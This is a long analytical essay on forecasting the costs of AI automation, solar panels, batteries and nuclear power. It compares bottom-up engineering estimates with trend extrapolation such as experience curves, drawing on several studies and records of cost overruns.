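The 2024 study assumes that a firm automates a task completely or not at all. In March 2026, Li and colleagues, largely the same team, dropped that assumption. In their version, a hospital could buy software that narrows the possible findings on a scan to a few and have a radiologist choose among them.

To estimate how much labor such a system saves, they use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Sorting an item into one of eight equally likely categories takes three yes-or-no questions. If the software narrows the choice to two categories, one question remains, so it has done two-thirds of the work. In general,

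share of labor replaced = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone has looked at the image, and H_AI is the uncertainty that remains after the software has analyzed it. H_required is the uncertainty that remains when a person does the job to the usual standard, which is not zero because people make mistakes too. A task has higher entropy, and so counts as more complex, when it involves more judgments or more possible answers to each. Inspecting a light truck involves about twenty judgments, most as simple as whether there is enough oil. Identifying an animal is one judgment with hundreds of possible answers.

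The usual standard comes from a survey of 3,778 people recruited online in 2023. Respondents estimated the typical error rate of people who do the task and the error rate of someone guessing blindfolded. They were US adults with at least two years of work experience who said they were familiar with an occupation, though Li and colleagues call them domain experts. The language model GPT-4o estimated how many judgments each task involves, and five researchers reviewed its answers.

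Partial automation often costs less because the last errors are the most expensive to remove. The team trained an image model in 80 configurations that varied in data, model size and task difficulty, and fitted a curve to the results. For a yes-or-no judgment, the curve implies that a small system replaces 80% of the labor, and that a system with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation replaces 91%. A firm with few workers on the task will not pay for a hundred times as much computing to replace another 11% of the labor, so it buys the small system and keeps someone to finish the work. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase in data and computation raises the share of labor replaced from 35% to 75%, which a large firm might well pay for.

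Li and colleagues assume that a person's working time falls in proportion to the uncertainty the software removes. This is the weak step in their argument. Their main support for it is laboratory research on how quickly people choose among options, but a radiologist deciding between two diagnoses may have to study the scan as carefully as one deciding among eight. If so, partial automation saves less than they estimate.

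When each firm needs its own system, the study finds that 10.8% of the pay for vision work is worth automating, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are tiny. The drop from 23% in the 2024 study to 11% here reflects different methods and assumptions, so it does not show that the economics got worse. The 2024 study counted all the pay for any task worth automating, while this one counts only the labor that the software replaces. This one also raises engineering costs by about a fifth for wage growth and assumes that eight people label each image.

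When all the firms in an industry group share a system, the proportion worth automating rises from 10.8% to 96.7%. Sharing across the whole economy raises it to 99.6%, though this is still under 4% of all US pay. How much is worth automating therefore depends mostly on how many users share a system. Airport security screening, for example, suits a shared system. Screeners spend 24% of their time on vision tasks, usually with only a few possible answers, and an industry-wide system could replace nearly all of that work. Zoologists spend 13% of their time identifying and counting species, and an industry-wide system would replace less than half of that work.

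Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation, but their results support this only for firms that don't share systems. When firms share systems across the economy, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percentage points. So whether people keep part of these tasks also depends on how widely firms share systems, which the researchers assume rather than predict.

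### What general-purpose models change

One objection is that firms no longer have to build anything. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the kinds of tasks that researchers pay people online to do. The two best models got 82.5% right for less than 25 cents a task on average, and a cheaper one got 78% right for 3 cents. The paper suggests that cost is already a negligible barrier to high-quality automation.

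A general model removes much of the fixed cost of automation, which matters more than low running costs. Running costs were never the barrier, since the bakery's custom system would have cost only $240 a year to run. The developer of a general model has already paid for the training and the data, and recovers the money from all its customers. A baker can photograph a sack of flour and ask a chatbot whether it looks spoiled, without involving engineers. In effect, firms that buy a general model by the token already share a system across the whole economy, and the two studies found 88% and 99.6% of the work worth automating in that case.

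Supporters of counting these costs reply that even when firms share a model, each has to fit it to its own workplace, which Brookings calls the "last mile". One manufacturer interviewed for the 2024 study wanted software to identify its own parts from customers' photos of broken ones. No outside developer is likely to have enough pictures of those parts. A newer model might be able to identify them by consulting the firm's catalogue, but someone would still have to photograph the parts, keep the catalogue up to date and connect it to the ordering system.

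Similarly, Thompson said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that an AI that checks patients in at a doctor's office soon needs access to private medical records, and that arranging this access is a project in itself. Acemoglu said on the same podcast that most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use applications built on the general models. He doubted that it would be productive for every company to develop its own.

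Svanberg and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. Their bare-bones system assumes that an existing model already suits the task, or nearly does, so the firm pays only for a small engineering team. That team still costs $720,000 over five years, and a bakery would need about 55 bakers to justify the expense. This estimate now looks too pessimistic for many tasks. It assumes two engineers who spend most of their time on the system for six months and about a third of it after that, but many firms use a chatbot without hiring any engineers. Acemoglu singled out coding as the field where AI is already quite capable. If agents can write the software that connects them to a firm's systems, engineering costs will fall too.

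A fairly small cost can still stop a small firm from automating. In the bookkeeping example, the agent saved $49 a run before the cost of connecting it to the bank and the ledger. Over sixty runs that is $2,940, so a firm with a single set of accounts would turn down any connection that cost more. The reply to the objection is right for such firms, but the remaining fixed cost can now be thousands of dollars instead of millions. The 23% is therefore probably too low for work that a general model can do without modification.

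The main unknown is still how much work this adaptation takes. In 2024 Svanberg and colleagues left it to future research to measure the share of language tasks that need no special training. They expected language models to need less adapting than vision models, because language carries over better from one setting to another and firms already have large stores of text. In March 2026 Li and colleagues wrote that general models were sold at a known price per use, but that agents built for particular industries were generally not yet available. If such agents become common, many firms will share the cost of adaptation as well.

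Bottom-up models of general AI have started to count the cost of using a system instead of the cost of building one. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models firms adopting language models for information systems and security work, adds the price of the technology to the cost of the staff time still needed, including time to write prompts and check answers. With language models, errors and checking matter more relative to the fixed cost.

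### A bottom-up estimate of 20 million jobs

Both computer-vision studies predict gradual change, but not all bottom-up estimates do. In *What Economists Are Missing About AI*, Verschuere and Cameron (2026) work up from tasks to jobs to sectors and predict that AI will eliminate about 20 million US jobs in the long run (range 19 to 21 million). They contrast this with the 10 to 12 million implied by a Goldman Sachs estimate, which applies a single percentage to the whole workforce.

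They begin with the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete from end to end. The remaining tasks limit how much faster the whole job can be done. If people must still do a fifth of the work, the job can be done at most five times as fast, however quick the AI is. Adding up the jobs in each sector gives its ceiling: 12% for construction, 68% for information, technology and finance, and 75% for customer service. They then estimate how quickly each sector approaches its ceiling, with separate rates for AI becoming able to do a task, firms providing the tools, workers reorganizing around them, and employers cutting jobs.

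Working sector by sector can raise an estimate because it shows where the exposed jobs are. A single percentage for the whole workforce may miss a sector such as customer service, where AI could take over most of the work. But this estimate is bottom-up mainly in being disaggregated, as in energy economics. The article represents obstacles to adoption as rates of spread and leaves out the cost of building or adapting a system, so it would miss a bakery too small to automate, which the computer-vision studies capture. The article also states that the ceilings will not rise as AI improves, a strong claim if robots get better at physical work. Its authors work for a trading firm and disclose that they could gain if AI-related assets rise in value.

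The authors attribute the gap between the two job figures to method, but some of it may come from the different periods covered. Their figure of 20 million is a long-run total, while the lower figure matches Goldman Sachs' March forecast in *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) that AI would displace 6–7% of workers over about ten years. Goldman also expects new jobs to absorb these workers eventually.

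The gap has since narrowed. By early July, according to the OECD's *Goldman Sachs Economist Warns AI May Displace 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), Goldman's estimate had reached 9% of workers. The bank multiplies the productivity gain it expects from AI by the share of workers displaced in the past for each 1% gain in productivity. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Goldman expected a 15% gain, the same as in the later estimate, so the increase seems to come from a rise in the displacement rate from about 0.4% to 0.6%. That change added about 4 million workers to the top-down figure, closing almost half of its gap with the bottom-up one.

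## The case for extrapolating measured costs: solar and batteries

Svanberg and colleagues could estimate what a computer-vision system cost in 2022, but they had to guess how fast that cost would fall. Their projected automation dates depended heavily on that guess. Epoch likewise had to choose the rates of progress in GATE.

Forecasters who extrapolate trends take the rate from past costs instead. They attach a margin of error, which they check by measuring how far off the same method would have been at earlier dates. They argue that this works better than modelling an idealized system, which requires an assumption about how far costs can fall, and better than adding up the improvements that engineers expect in each part. Most of their evidence comes from energy, because solar panels and batteries have long price records and many old forecasts to check.

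### The experience curve

Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing is the origin of the experience curve, also called Wright's law. In its simplest form,

cost = a × Z^(−b)

Z is cumulative production, meaning every unit made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever Z was before. The learning rate is the percentage that each doubling takes off:

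learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. At that rate, something that costs $100 now will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. After ten doublings it will cost $100 × 0.8^10, or $10.74, a fall of 89%.

Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024. That takes 26 years if cumulative production grows by 30% a year and 73 years if it grows by 10%. A forecaster therefore needs both the learning rate and the growth rate of production to predict when costs will fall to a given level.

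Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated the curve for 51 products. Their estimates, converted here to percentages, differ enormously:

| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Primary aluminum | 2% | 10% | 13% |
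| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| Milk | 2% | 0.7% | 83% |

Milk has the highest learning rate in the table, even though the proxy for its cost fell by only 2% a year. Its cumulative production grew so slowly that one doubling would take about a century, and the learning rate counts all the progress of that century as the effect of a single doubling. It is therefore not a sensible measure of how quickly farmers learn.

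The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell Wright's law from a simpler rule, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. Forecasters call this rule a generalized Moore's law, after the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. When production grows at a steady rate, the two rules give the same forecast. Lafond and colleagues found that this was close to true for most of their products, because the running total of production is smooth even when yearly output varies.

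### Turning a trend into probabilities

A trend line gives one number for each future year, which is of little use to someone deciding whether to buy now or wait. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced the line with a range of probabilities. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random surprise:

log(this year's cost) = log(last year's cost) + μ + surprise

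The trend μ is negative if costs are falling. A surprise permanently shifts the path, so a bad year raises the forecast for every year after it. If K is the typical size of a surprise, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term measures the error from surprises that accumulate over time, and the second measures the error from estimating the trend with limited data. With five past changes and a forecast 20 years ahead, the two terms are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the true trend. With 33 past changes, the second term falls to 12. Forecasts for technologies with short records, such as AI agents, therefore need very wide ranges.

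Farmer and Lafond also had to allow for surprises that carry over from one year to the next. Without this adjustment, the formula underestimated squared errors by about half.

Their example is solar modules, the panels without the mounting, wiring and labor. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year, with yearly deviations from that trend of about 15%. Continuing the trend to 2030 gives a middle forecast of 15 cents. The same settings give a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.13, and a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Even with a range this wide, a buyer choosing between solar and a rival whose price isn't falling can calculate the odds that solar will be cheaper by a given year.

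To test the method, Farmer and Lafond went back to every possible year in the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors and polystyrene to Japanese beer. At each date they used only the six most recent years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with how far ahead they looked about as fast as the formula implied, and were spread about as widely as it predicted. Using more past data improved the forecasts. Beyond about 11 years, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

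This is unusually good evidence for a forecasting method, but it is weaker than 6,391 forecasts might suggest, because the forecasts overlap and a single price shock affects many of them. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the overlap by running the same test on thousands of simulated datasets. They also set the strength of the carry-over between years at 0.63 because that value matched the errors. The average from the individual technologies, about 0.25, would have made the margins of error too narrow. They therefore partly fitted the margins of error to the same data they used to test them, although this single setting worked across 20 forecast distances.

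Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with experience curves, treating the future growth of production as known. The forecasts were only slightly better than those based on time alone, although knowing future production should have helped a lot. A forecast that assumes current trends will continue can therefore ignore production with little loss of accuracy. The experience curve is more useful for estimating how costs would change if production grew faster or slower than before, provided that production causes costs to fall.

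### What energy models expected of solar

Trend extrapolation looks best when compared with integrated assessment models of energy and climate. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine modelling teams had produced them for a single comparison project. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and every projection was below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year.

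Over ten years, the average projected fall of 2.6% a year would leave the cost of solar at 77% of its starting level, and the most optimistic projection, 6% a year, would leave it at 54%. The actual cost in 2020 was about 20% of its starting level, so the average projection was nearly four times too high and the most optimistic was more than two and a half times too high.

A 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs, based on a plain experience curve, was far more accurate than any projection at the time from these models or the International Energy Agency (IEA). It is only one forecast, but it has an advantage over any backtest because it was made before the outcome was known.

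The modellers call these numbers projections rather than predictions because each depends on assumed policies. The 2,905 projections also came from only nine teams, so they reflect a few mistaken views repeated across many scenarios. But the scenarios included strong climate policies and rapid innovation, and every one was wrong in the same direction. Way and colleagues add that the models did better with mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

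Many of the models already contained an experience curve, but the limits modellers added to it caused trouble. A model that minimises the cost of the energy system, and in which building solar makes solar cheaper, tends to put almost everything into solar at once. To prevent this, modellers limited how quickly solar could grow and set a floor below which its cost could not fall.

Way and colleagues collected minimum costs, or "floors", that modellers had reported for solar between 1997 and 2020. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and later versions of the same models had lower ones, with little explanation of how the modellers had chosen them. A floor can distort a forecast well before costs reach it, because in some models costs fall more slowly as they approach the floor. Way and colleagues found no evidence that would justify a floor for solar. They accept that one may make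 sense for biofuels, since farmers can sell crops as food if energy prices fall too low.

The growth limits may have caused as much error as the cost floors. With a learning rate of 23%, costs fall by about 13% a year if cumulative production grows by 44% a year, the average growth of solar energy over 30 years. They fall by less than 4% a year if it grows by 10%. A modeller who used the right learning rate but assumed such slow growth would still have missed most of the decline.

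### Newer projections and expert judgment

Projections have improved since then, but *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) found that many were still too high. The paper compared market costs with more than 150 scenarios from 40 studies, nearly all published from 2020 onward. It put the current cost of a large solar plant at under $500 per kilowatt. The average projections ranged from $350 to $1,050 for 2030 and from $160 to $630 for 2050. Many studies therefore expected solar to cost about as much in 2050 as it already did.

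One cause of the high projections was old data. Some studies take their costs from an earlier study that took them from an even older one, and Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues suspect that one high projection for Europe used figures from 2015. Another cause was that some studies assumed low learning rates. One study used about 9% for rooftop solar, while another study used 25% for modules, 20% for inverters and 10% for the rest of a large plant. Official expectations can also adjust slowly. In 2015 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory projected that a large solar plant would cost $1,500 per kilowatt in 2050. By 2024 it had cut this to $700, still well above the market cost in the review.

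Few of the 40 studies explained how they had forecast costs, and almost all of those that did had used learning curves. This weakens any claim that learning curves themselves make forecasts accurate. A forecaster who starts from an old price or picks a cautious learning rate can use the right formula and still be badly wrong. The case for extrapolation is a case for starting from current measurements and extending the measured trend without adjusting it.

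Some projections in the review were not too pessimistic. Projected investment costs for wind were mostly within the range of actual costs, although onshore costs were falling faster than projected. The average cost of electricity from rooftop solar was higher than even the highest projections. Rooftop systems need salespeople, permits and installers for each house, and the cost of these has not followed the price of panels down.

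Asking experts is the main alternative when data are scarce. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies, made forecasts from past dates using Wright's law and Moore's law, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The statistical forecasts had middle values closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. Despite their worse record, experts tended to be more confident about 2030, giving narrower ranges than the statistical methods.

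All the methods, including extrapolation, underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found slight optimism at long forecast horizons, which suggests that the years before 2019 were unusually good for clean energy. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, the European climate research center where one of the authors works, cautions that the study covered one period and a set of related technologies. The six technologies benefited from the same subsidies and the same growth in Chinese manufacturing, so they are not six independent tests.

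Experts may forecast cautiously because they fear ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, for *Is solar power getting cheaper*, that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. Solar costs fell by 80% between 2010 and 2020. Extrapolating a statistical trend doesn't require the result to sound plausible, but the person who publishes it also has a reputation to protect and may be tempted to set a minimum below which the forecast cost can't fall.

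### Batteries

Lithium-ion batteries are a useful second case because they went from cameras and laptops to cars and power grids, and a change of market could easily have broken the trend. In the working-paper version of their study, Way and colleagues (2021) report that production grew by 30% a year from 1995 to 2018 while costs fell by 12% a year, or about 95% over the whole period. At those rates, production doubled every 2.6 years and costs fell by 29% with each doubling. If cumulative production grew as fast as yearly production, that 29% is the learning rate, which is somewhat higher than for solar.

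When Way and colleagues applied their method to past battery data, most later costs fell within its 95% forecast ranges. The test used the actual growth in production after each forecast date, which a forecaster at the time would not have known. The same test on electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water, gave much less accurate forecasts because the record was short and erratic, but the forecast ranges were wide enough to reflect this.

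Forecasters who started from old battery prices did worse. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues attribute one high IEA projection from 2020 to its use of 2015 battery costs with a 16% learning rate. They think the learning rate could be right and blame the starting costs. If a product gets 12% cheaper every year, a forecast that treats a five-year-old price as current will be about 90% too high throughout.

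The average price of a battery pack rose in 2022, after years of decline, as lithium and other materials became more expensive. The rise contradicts a forecast of a steady 12% annual fall, but a probability forecast allows for it. With the yearly trend and variation that Way and colleagues estimated for batteries, the chance of a rise in any given year is about 6%. Solar module prices also rose in the mid-2000s and again in 2021, when polysilicon became expensive, and then resumed their decline.

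Battery packs also became cheaper. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average pack price at $139 per kilowatt-hour in 2023, a record low. For complete storage systems that can discharge for four hours, Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues report a cost of about $100 per kilowatt-hour, more than 60% below the 2023 cost. Most of the projections they reviewed were for $125 to $180 in 2030 and $75 to $115 in 2050, so storage reached the 2050 range about 25 years early.

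Part of this gap comes from the studies counting different things. A US projection of almost $200 for 2050 includes permits, land, levies and connecting the system, which other studies leave out. The price of a battery pack also differs from the price of an installed system. A firm deciding whether to buy storage needs to know the installed cost, so even an excellent forecast of pack prices could give the wrong break-even date.

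### Does production cause the decline?

Way and colleagues specify several scenarios for how much solar and storage the world will build, rather than forecasting it, and then forecast costs within each. In the fastest scenario, the 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. All of the forecast probabilities are conditional on a scenario, and how likely that scenario is remains a matter of judgment.

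Extrapolating production has a worse record than extrapolating cost. Farmer and Lafond noted in a 2015 paper that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate. That share is now out of reach. Figures in Baumgärtner (2025), *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, imply that all clean sources together, including hydropower and nuclear, supplied only about 39% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to stray from its trend, and they did not give a probability for this forecast.

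A more basic objection is that the experience curve may get cause and effect backwards. Falling costs also raise production, because cheaper panels attract more buyers. Suppose costs fall by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, such as better materials from other industries, while production grows by 30% a year. The data will show a learning rate of 24% even though nobody has learned anything from making the product. In that case, subsidizing production would not lower costs.

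US military production in the Second World War comes close to an experiment on whether making more of something lowers its cost. The government ordered tanks and aircraft because it needed them to win, whatever they cost, so low prices could not have been the main reason for high production. Way and colleagues describe a study of wartime records that attributed about half of the fall in costs to the growth in production of each item and half to a general improvement over time. If that split holds elsewhere, an experience curve that ignores the general trend exaggerates both how much a subsidy or a surge in buying will speed up the fall in costs and how much that fall will slow when a market fills up.

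If agents keep spreading at their recent rate, a forecaster has little need to know whether wider use or the passage of time is making them cheaper. The distinction matters most for predicting the effect of a break from the past, such as a doubling of investment, and the cost record alone may not be enough to make that prediction.

### What a breakdown into parts adds

Engineers can often explain a past decline in the cost of solar panels by dividing the cost into factors such as silicon, factory size and efficiency, and calculating how much each contributed. They can use such models to answer what-if questions that cannot be answered from a trend, but Baumgärtner concludes from a review of earlier comparisons that statistical models have forecast more accurately. This makes sense, because engineers still have to estimate how much each factor will improve next, and they have no estimate for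 improvements that nobody has thought of.

That advantage disappears when the parts change at very different rates. Suppose equipment and installation each make up half of a system's cost, and equipment has a learning rate of 20% while installation never gets cheaper. After ten doublings, the equipment costs 89% less, but the whole system costs only 45% less. The total seems to fall steadily in the early years, then flattens because nearly all of the remaining cost is installation. A forecaster who looked only at the total would not predict the flattening.

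Farmer and Lafond reason this way about coal power. Fuel makes up roughly 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has shown no long-term decline in 150 years, so the total cost of the electricity cannot fall much below the cost of the fuel, however cheap the plants become. They also stress that their solar forecast covers only modules, because the other costs of a solar plant had fallen more slowly and lacked a consistent record.

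Baumgärtner combines the two approaches by dividing the cost of solar and wind power into components and making a statistical forecast for each. He finds that solar will probably keep getting cheaper, while wind may soon reach a cost floor. Way and colleagues were right that modellers had set floors without evidence, but some technologies may still have one.

The choice of how to divide the cost also affects the forecast. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolyzers, found that reasonable models with the same learning rate could give materially different costs. The results depended on whether experience with one variant of the technology, region or part of a project also lowered costs in the others. Falls in the cost of an imported component may spread worldwide, while falls in the cost of local installation may not.

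Experts can also contribute more usefully by rating a technology's components than by guessing its future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex each component is and how much it has to be customized for each site. Researchers then match those ratings to the learning rates of similar components in the past. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging for new technologies with little price history, although wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily. The method also makes expert judgment and extrapolation harder to compare, because it combines engineers' breakdown of a technology with learning rates from measured trends.

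Extrapolation has therefore beaten component-by-component estimates mainly where someone had to guess how each component would improve, which does not establish that forecasters can ignore the components. For AI agents, a trend in token prices cannot stand in for a trend in the full cost of deployment unless the costs of checking, integration and failures are falling at a similar rate.

### The technologies left out

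All of these tests are biased toward success. Researchers took many of their cost records from earlier papers on experience curves, whose authors had little reason to write about products that never got cheaper. A large share of the data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group and covers chemicals in a period of rapid growth. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their products are not a representative sample. Way and colleagues note that for the vast majority of technologies, inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly flat.

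Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by dropping 13 of their original 66 technologies, including corn, crude oil and nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, including years that came after most of the forecasts in the test. A forecaster working in 1980 could not have known which technologies would still be improving decades later.

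This doesn't invalidate the method, which extends a technology's past cost trend whether that trend is falling, flat or rising. Farmer and Lafond also repeated the test with random halves of their sample and got similar results. But every half came from the same 53 successes, so the check could not show how the method performs when a promising decline stops or reverses. Their margins of error are probably too narrow for any technology that might not succeed, which includes every new one. Solar cells and nuclear reactors both entered practical use in the late 1950s, when neither had a cost record from which anyone could have forecast that only solar cells would become cheap.

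## Nuclear power: paper designs against built plants

Forecasters mostly underestimated the cost of nuclear power, unlike that of solar, which energy modellers expected to stay expensive. Hyman Rickover, who headed the naval reactors branch of the US Atomic Energy Commission, described this mistake in *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (1953), before anyone had built a commercial plant. He wrote that "academic" reactors, which exist only in studies, are small, simple and cheap, and need little development because they mostly use off-the-shelf parts. Practical reactors, he said, are under construction, large, complicated, expensive and behind schedule, and their builders spend an immense amount of effort on "apparently trivial items" such as corrosion.

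Rickover's example was fuel. A typical academic design assumed uranium rods that would yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat per ton, in water at 600 °F, inside a simple metal casing. No real rod of this type had exceeded 4,000, and eight years of work had not produced a casing that performed well even at 200 °F. Water-cooled reactors have since passed 60,000, so what the academic designers assumed was possible, but they had left out the time and money it would take to achieve. A forecaster can be right about what a technology will eventually do and still be wrong by decades about when it will become profitable.

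He also explained why decision-makers hear mostly from optimists. People with paper reactors have time to give talks, and they speak confidently because they don't know what will go wrong, while those building real reactors "speak less and worry more."

Estimates for a reactor that exists only on paper are bottom-up in the energy economist's sense, and they can be tested against the long history of nuclear power.

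### The American record

US plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction.

The rise in nuclear plant costs was a forecasting error, because forecasters didn't expect it. A 1982 analysis of 75 US plants found that final costs were two to four times the first estimates, and that estimates kept rising during construction. In Washington State, the estimated cost of several plants rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion. The utility cancelled them and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds.

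*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) compares the learning rates that planners assume with the actual record. A learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time capacity doubles. One international guideline sets it at 6% once the industry has built 8 gigawatts of a design, and the scenarios behind the IPCC's climate modelling use rates of 1% to 7%. The actual rate for 107 US plants was −115%, which means that cost rose by 115% with each doubling.

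The researchers also looked separately at the four standard reactor designs with more than 8 gigawatts built in the US, because an average could hide a good design among several bad ones. Costs rose for all four. The first plant was the cheapest in three of the designs and among the cheapest in the fourth.

Like the learning rate for milk, the −115% reflects more than production, because American safety rules were multiplying in the 1970s. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The figure shows that anyone who counted on repetition to bring costs down was badly wrong, but it doesn't prove that building one reactor makes the next more expensive.

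### The French program

France avoided much of the American disorder. A single state utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches under stable regulation, starting with a proven US design built under license. By 2000 it had built 58, which supplied close to 80% of the country's electricity. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, considers this the most successful expansion of a complex technology in the recent history of industrialized countries. Even so, he found that the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt rose from 4,200 francs for the early reactors to 14,500 for the last ones, a factor of about 3.5.

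Grubler had no cost data for individual reactors, so he inferred their costs by dividing each year's total spending among the reactors then under construction. He tried 24 combinations of assumptions about how builders spend money over time, and the resulting cost increase ranged from threefold to 4.2-fold.

His data on construction times suggest where the trouble began:

| Series | Size (megawatts) | Reactors built | Average construction time (months) |
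|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 63 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 65 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 67 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 90 |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 126 |

The first 34 reactors were similar, and EDF built them at a nearly constant pace. Each later design took longer to build. EDF wanted bigger units for economies of scale, manufacturers wanted more French components, and the atomic energy commission wanted an entirely French reactor, which became the N4. Grubler blames these changes for most of the rise in cost and thinks safety improvements contributed little.

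Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, found a smaller increase than Grubler had, using construction costs that the French state auditor published in 2012. They also found evidence that builders learned when they repeated a reactor of the same size and type. According to Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, the auditor's figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs. Grubler has an interest in that argument because it supports his own estimate. The size of the French increase is still in doubt, but both sides found that moving to new and larger designs made reactors more expensive.

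EDF's forecasters improved once they had real plants to learn from. In 1976 they expected reactors in 1985 to cost less than 6,500 francs per kilowatt. EDF then completed the program's first reactor, at Fessenheim, two years late. By 1978 the forecast for 1985 was about 7,800 francs, and Grubler's estimate of the actual cost is 7,833. But in the 1990s official projections left out the N4 reactors' overruns, which insiders must have known about, and Grubler concludes that officials were by then using the projections to advertise the program.

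### South Korea and the dispute over other countries

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) argued that the US and France had given nuclear power an undeserved reputation for rising costs. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs had risen far less in many countries than in the US, and in South Korea they had fallen steadily, by half since the first reactor in 1971. The paper concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

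South Korea started with large imported reactors rather than small experimental ones, and developed its own design later. One utility designs, builds, owns and runs all the country's plants. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the authors worked, suggests that these arrangements helped keep costs down.

The paper drew two hostile replies. Koomey and colleagues pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where overnight costs seemed to fall after the early years, and that the Korean figures came from the utility itself and had not been independently audited. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, noted that the paper's count of Korean reactors varied from 24 to 28. They suspected that the utility had supplied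 estimates for unfinished reactors, which would mix projected costs with actual ones. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, but this does not replace an independent audit.

Both replies also objected that overnight costs leave out interest. Lovering and colleagues themselves put interest at an average of 46% of the up-front cost of a US reactor, and interest grows when construction runs late.

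If the Korean figures are sound, Lovering and colleagues have a fair case against the idea that nuclear costs must always rise, since one country with falling costs is enough to refute it. But the direct measure of forecasting error is a plant's overrun, the gap between its budget and its final cost, rather than the cost trend across plants. Gilbert and colleagues found that more than 97% of 180 reactors built in seven countries between 1969 and 2005 went over budget, half of them by at least 65%.

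They also report average overruns for different kinds of energy project:

| Type of project | Average overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | 117% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 71% |
| Coal, gas and other thermal plants | 13% |
| Wind farms | 8% |
| Solar facilities | 1% |

Budgets for individual solar farms were almost exactly right on average, even though long-range projections of solar costs were poor. The people who set the budgets could look up the current price of a panel and had plenty of earlier installations to go by. A bottom-up estimate can evidently be very accurate for something that people have already built many times, even when nobody can say what it will cost in ten years.

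### Vogtle and NuScale

In 2009 Georgia Power and its partners began building two reactors at Plant Vogtle, with an original budget of $14 billion, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. They finished in 2024, seven years late. Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* gives the final cost as $36.8 billion, about 2.6 times the budget. S&P Global (2024) warns that the total is hard to establish because each owner had its own financing costs and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the original builder, brought in $3.7 billion. Witnesses at state hearings in late 2023 put the total at $32 billion to $35 billion or higher. When Eash-Gates and colleagues wrote in 2020, eleven years into construction, the estimate was $25 billion.

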